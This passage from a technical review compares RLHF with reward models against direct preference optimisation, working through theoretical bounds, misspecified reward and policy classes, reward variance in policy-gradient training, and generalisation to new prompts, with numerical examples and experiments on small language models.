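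In Xu and colleagues' experiments, PPO with a KL penalty and DPO scored about the same on summarisation, and DPO scored higher on film reviews. RLHF therefore doesn't consistently perform better, and the outcome seems to depend heavily on the quality of the reward model.

### Bounds for linear rewards and log-linear policies

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derive bounds for both methods. They assume that people choose according to the BTL model and that the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and is linear in d_R features. Policies are log-linear, meaning a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of d_P features. The policy's features must be able to express every linear reward, and the reference policy must be log-linear, so that the best KL-penalised policy is also log-linear in these features.

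Both methods lose some true reward to the KL penalty. Apart from that loss and factors for coverage, the bounds are of order

√(d_R/n) for RLHF, and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

With 4,096 features of each kind, 100,000 comparisons and all constants set to 1, the bound for RLHF is 0.20. The bound for DPO is 0.04 at β = 1 and 0.20 at β = 0.2. At β = 0.02 it is 2, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1. Nika and colleagues conclude that when the dimensions are equal, RLHF does better on small datasets and DPO does better on very large ones.

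If the two methods also share the same features, they return the same policy, so this difference comes from the proofs. The bound for RLHF relies on Lemma 3.1 and has its square-root rate, while the proof for DPO uses the smoothness of the penalised objective. Wu and colleagues later proved a rate of 1/n for a plain MLE reward with a KL penalty, judging the policy by its reward minus the penalty.

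A real difference can arise when the reward has fewer features than the policy. If d_R is 100 and d_P is 4,096, the RLHF bound falls to 0.03, while the DPO bound with the best β stays at 0.20. Nika and colleagues expect such differences mainly in tasks with many steps, where a simple goal can require a complicated strategy.

The coverage factor limits what either bound guarantees. It depends on the worst-measured direction in feature space, even if that direction is irrelevant to a good policy. In the four-response example, this factor grows like √n, so the bound for RLHF does not shrink as n grows.

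Nika and colleagues also consider a nonlinear true reward that lies within ε of a linear one. RLHF then loses up to 2ε more, however large the dataset. For DPO, the extra loss is at most the smaller of 2ε and a multiple of β times the KL divergence between the best log-linear policy and the true penalised optimum. They argue that DPO can remove this loss by letting β shrink like 1/√n, if the KL divergence stays bounded.

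That condition is hard to meet because log-probabilities depend on the reward divided by β. In the example where people like medium responses and dislike long ones, training a length-only policy on comparisons of short and medium responses leads it to favour long responses. As β shrinks, the policy's KL divergence from the optimum grows like 2/β. Multiplying by β gives a loss of 2, the same as for RLHF with a length-only reward.

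### Which class is wrong

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares the methods with unlimited data and exact optimisation, without assuming linearity. It scores each policy by true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy class does not | RLHF at least as good | Either can win; equal if the classes match |

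The length example shows how RLHF gains from a good reward model when the policy class is too small. Suppose the reward model has features x and x², so it learns the true rewards of 0, 1 and −1 for short, medium and long responses. The policy's probabilities are proportional to exp(θx), so they can only rise or fall steadily with length. The reference policy gives each length equal probability, people compare responses sampled from it, and β is 0.1.

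RLHF's reward model ranks medium responses highest, and RLHF then looks for the allowed policy with the highest reward after the KL penalty. The resulting policy moderately prefers short responses but still gives medium ones about 27% of the probability, and its true reward is 0.15. DPO instead fits a straight line to the comparisons. The best line has a slope of −0.43, and dividing this slope by β produces an extreme preference for short responses, with a true reward of only 0.01. After the KL penalty, the scores are 0.13 for RLHF and −0.09 for DPO.

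Fresh samples do not always close such a gap. The paper proves that in some cases online DPO remains worse than RLHF even with a sampling rule designed to close it. But when both classes are wrong in matching ways, online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO, because new comparisons make the fit more accurate on the responses the policy now generates.

The experiments used GPT-2 large, a language model with 774 million parameters, and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. To weaken the policy, the researchers froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its head and last block. With the true reward and a weak policy, RLHF did better than online DPO, but it did worse with a weak reward model and a full policy. It also did worse when both were weakened, which the paper attributes to an especially weak reward model.

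These results agree with the theory, but the strong-reward condition used the harmlessness model itself as the reward. It therefore shows how much a perfect reward helps, but doesn't test whether developers can learn one from comparisons.

### Rewards that are simpler than policies

A policy has to generate a good response, while a reward model only has to recognise one. Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a maze, where checking that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall is easier than choosing the right direction at every junction.

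They argue that RLHF benefits from this difference even when its reward model and policy have the same architecture. Networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. If a simple reward explains the comparisons, reward training finds it, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search among all policies. A theorem confirms part of the argument, taking the preference for simple rewards as given. If reinforcement learning loses nothing in turning the reward into a policy, and the simple reward class contains the reward implied by the best restricted policy, RLHF is equivalent to maximum likelihood over that smaller set of policies.

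Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models on the TL;DR summarisation data to look for an advantage from online training where their equivalence theorem predicts none. The reward model and the policy started from the same supervised model and learned from the same comparisons. For online training, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. They changed only the training data from offline DPO, keeping the same optimiser and number of gradient steps.

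Online DPO still won more comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also further improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human judgements. The improvement also appeared in the objective that both methods were meant to optimise, so it was not just an effect of using GPT-4o as the judge.

Swamy and colleagues then tested other explanations:

- If additional samples simply made optimisation easier, more of them should help. Adding prompts nearly tripled the online training set but barely changed the win rate.
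- If reward models were better at using varied data, the advantage should disappear with narrow data. They collected a new dataset in which every response came from the supervised model. Online training still improved the offline DPO policy, though online training that started from the supervised model only matched offline DPO.
- If better regularisation towards the reference policy were the whole explanation, the advantage should disappear when both methods use the same regulariser. It did not.

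They also compared three ways of scoring responses. An ordinary reward model, which gives one score to the whole text, predicted held-out choices better than a model whose score is a sum of token log-probabilities. Adding the reference policy to that sum, as DPO does, lowered accuracy further. The three ranked in the same order when used for best-of-n sampling with increasing numbers of candidates. The reward learned for RLHF was therefore more accurate in practice, even though the models had nearly the same architecture and were trained on identical data.

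The evidence that this happens because the reward is simpler is less direct. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as larger ones, so a small model is enough to judge summaries. But this doesn't show that an optimal summarising policy needs a large model. The results are consistent with the hypothesis, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against it than against the alternatives.

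### A sparse reward can imply a dense policy

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* identifies one way a policy can be harder to learn than its reward. A language model generates one token at a time, so its optimal probability for an early token depends on which tokens are likely to follow.

Suppose a response has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 if the second is good, whatever the first is. After token A the reference policy continues with a good token half the time, and after token B it does so 10% of the time. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by

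(0.5e + 0.5) / (0.1e + 0.9) ≈ 1.59.

The reward does not depend on the first token, but the policy has to learn a preference for A that reflects the reference policy's behavior.

The paper uses this to prove a result about sample size in a two-token task with d features for each position. The part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only k of its d features, but the corresponding part of the optimal policy can depend on all d. With n compared pairs, a reward estimator that searches for the best k features has a squared error of order k log(d)/n on those pairs, while every estimator of the DPO policy has an error of at least order d/n when n is larger than about d².

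This separation is smaller in practice than the formulas suggest. In the earlier experiments with a frozen Llama model, the fitted reward used between 92 and 154 of 2,048 features. For those values, d is only 1.7 to 2.9 times k log(d). The lower bound for DPO also requires about 4 million comparisons, far more than InstructGPT had. Searching over subsets of features is computationally hard, and a practical estimator with an ℓ1 penalty has a proven error of order √(k log(d)/n), which exceeds the lower bound for DPO whenever n is above d². The theorem shows that a separation is possible, but not that ordinary reward training achieves it.

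To test sample efficiency, the researchers trained GPT-2 large either as a reward model or with DPO on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of helpfulness or safety, then measured how well each predicted preferences. The reward model did better than DPO as the data became scarcer. This fits the theory, although the experiment doesn't show that sparsity is the cause.

### An accurate reward that teaches slowly

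Most of the comparisons so far, like the analysis of the greedy policy, assume that training finds the best policy for a given reward. Real policies improve through many small steps, and the size of each step depends on how much the scores of sampled responses differ.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this difference by reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores across a policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart their scores are.

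The analysis covers policy-gradient training, which moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises its average score fastest. If V is the average reward variance at the start, the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least of order V^(−1/3). A thousandfold reduction in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly. It applies to any language model that chooses tokens through the usual softmax function, but assumes that training is continuous and the gradient is exact.

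The next example has four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The policy initially gives A and B almost half the probability each, and C and D one in a billion each.

| Response | True reward | Accurate reward model | Inaccurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The accurate model orders all six pairs correctly, while the inaccurate one orders only A and B correctly. But the reward variance is 0.25 under the inaccurate model and 0.000025 under the accurate one. If each response has its own adjustable parameter and there is no KL penalty, raising the probability of A to 90% takes 6.6 units of training time with the inaccurate model and 664 with the accurate one. Training on exact gradients with the inaccurate model would eventually favour D, but a run that sampled only a few hundred thousand responses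 would probably never encounter D.

Razin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible for almost any pair of accuracy levels, but their proof covers only policies with a separate parameter for every response. They also prove that the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another slowly, because the two policies typically produce different responses. InstructGPT's single reward model may therefore not have trained policies of every size equally quickly.

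Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. They used sampled responses, standard RLHF datasets and common policy-gradient methods, and put the rewards on comparable scales. Variance and accuracy together influenced how fast the reward rose. In some cases, training on a learned reward produced a better policy than training on the true reward, because the learned reward had higher variance.

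Accuracy in this sense is a much weaker condition than a small error in Lemma 3.1. The accurate model in the table is off by 0.99 on the gap between A and B, and the lemma's measure of error includes that mistake if people compared A with B. A well-estimated BTL reward would reproduce the gap of 1, and training on it would be fast.

Training can be slow even with an exactly correct reward if good responses are rare. If response A has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1%, and all other responses are treated as a single alternative with a reward of 0, A takes about 506 units of time to reach a probability of 50%. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore matter partly because it makes good responses common enough for reinforcement learning to find.

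Low reward variance was probably not a serious obstacle for InstructGPT. Its contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they were equally likely to disagree on every pair of responses, that rate implies a reward gap of about 1.6 between the two responses. If the pairs were also typical of the starting policy's outputs, the reward variance was about 1.3.

The speed of policy training also depends on the algorithm. For log-linear policies, Nika and colleagues prove that, with an update that corrects for the geometry of the features, the remaining error in the policy stage falls like e^(−t)/β after t steps, with no term for reward variance. Their proof requires the features of every possible prompt and response in the training data to be linearly independent. With 4,096 features, that allows at most 4,096 combinations of prompt and response.

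### From training prompts to new prompts

Policy training uses a limited set of prompts, so a policy can also do well on those prompts and poorly on others. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for linear rewards in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They consider policies of the form π_ref · exp(θ · φ) and train θ by gradient ascent on reward minus a KL penalty. The rewards are known exactly, so n is the number of training prompts instead of the number of human comparisons.

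Their main tool is algorithmic stability. If replacing one training prompt hardly changes the policy's score on any prompt, the average score on the training prompts must be close to the average on new ones. They also assume that, as prompts accumulate, the training features cover more of feature space and leave less of any new feature vector outside it. The loss relative to the best policy is then at most of order

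T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2)

after T steps of gradient ascent. With stochastic gradients, which use samples of the data, the first term becomes T^(−1/8).

Ignoring constants, the second term would be about 0.006 for InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts. The stochastic optimisation term would be 0.21 even if each of its 256,000 episodes counted as a separate step, and halving it would take 256 times as many steps. The bound therefore suggests that generalisation to new prompts is the smaller problem, but the slow rate for optimisation may only be a result of the proof method.

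Li and colleagues also prove that, with enough prompts, the training objective has a single stationary point, the true θ, provided the policy's responses vary in every feature direction. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the smallest variance in any direction is at most 1/d, so with d = 4,096 the theorem would need more than 10¹⁴ prompts for rewards of ordinary size. They accept that requiring variation in every direction is unrealistic, so they introduce the weaker assumption. But their analysis under that assumption also requires the features of all responses to a prompt to be linearly independent, which limits each prompt to d possible responses, vastly fewer than a language model can produce.

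### Where reward estimation still matters

These results fit together if we split a policy's loss into three parts, as in the proof for pessimistic MLE, but measure it in true reward minus the KL penalty. Two parts come from the reward model's errors on the best policy and on the trained one, which the estimation theory is meant to control. The third, the optimisation loss, is the amount by which training falls short of the best policy for the learned reward. Low reward variance or poor generalisation to new prompts can make it large. Li and colleagues' analysis assumes a known reward, but it also applies to this third part because the learned reward is a fixed linear function once reward training ends. For this to hold, the prompts used to train the policy would have to be independent of the comparisons used to learn the reward.

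DPO has no optimisation loss, because every policy is exactly optimal for the reward it implies, but RLHF can have one. To beat DPO by a given amount, RLHF must therefore have a loss from reward errors that is smaller than DPO's by at least that amount. This requires learning a reward that is more accurate where it matters for the policy.

The argument that rewards are simpler than policies supplies a reason for those errors to be smaller, which the estimation account needed. The bound of Zhu and colleagues depends on the number of features and applies equally to DPO when both methods use the same features, so it can't explain RLHF's advantage in that case. Explaining that advantage requires showing that the reward can be learned from fewer comparisons than the policy. So far, the best evidence for this comes from experiments on small models.
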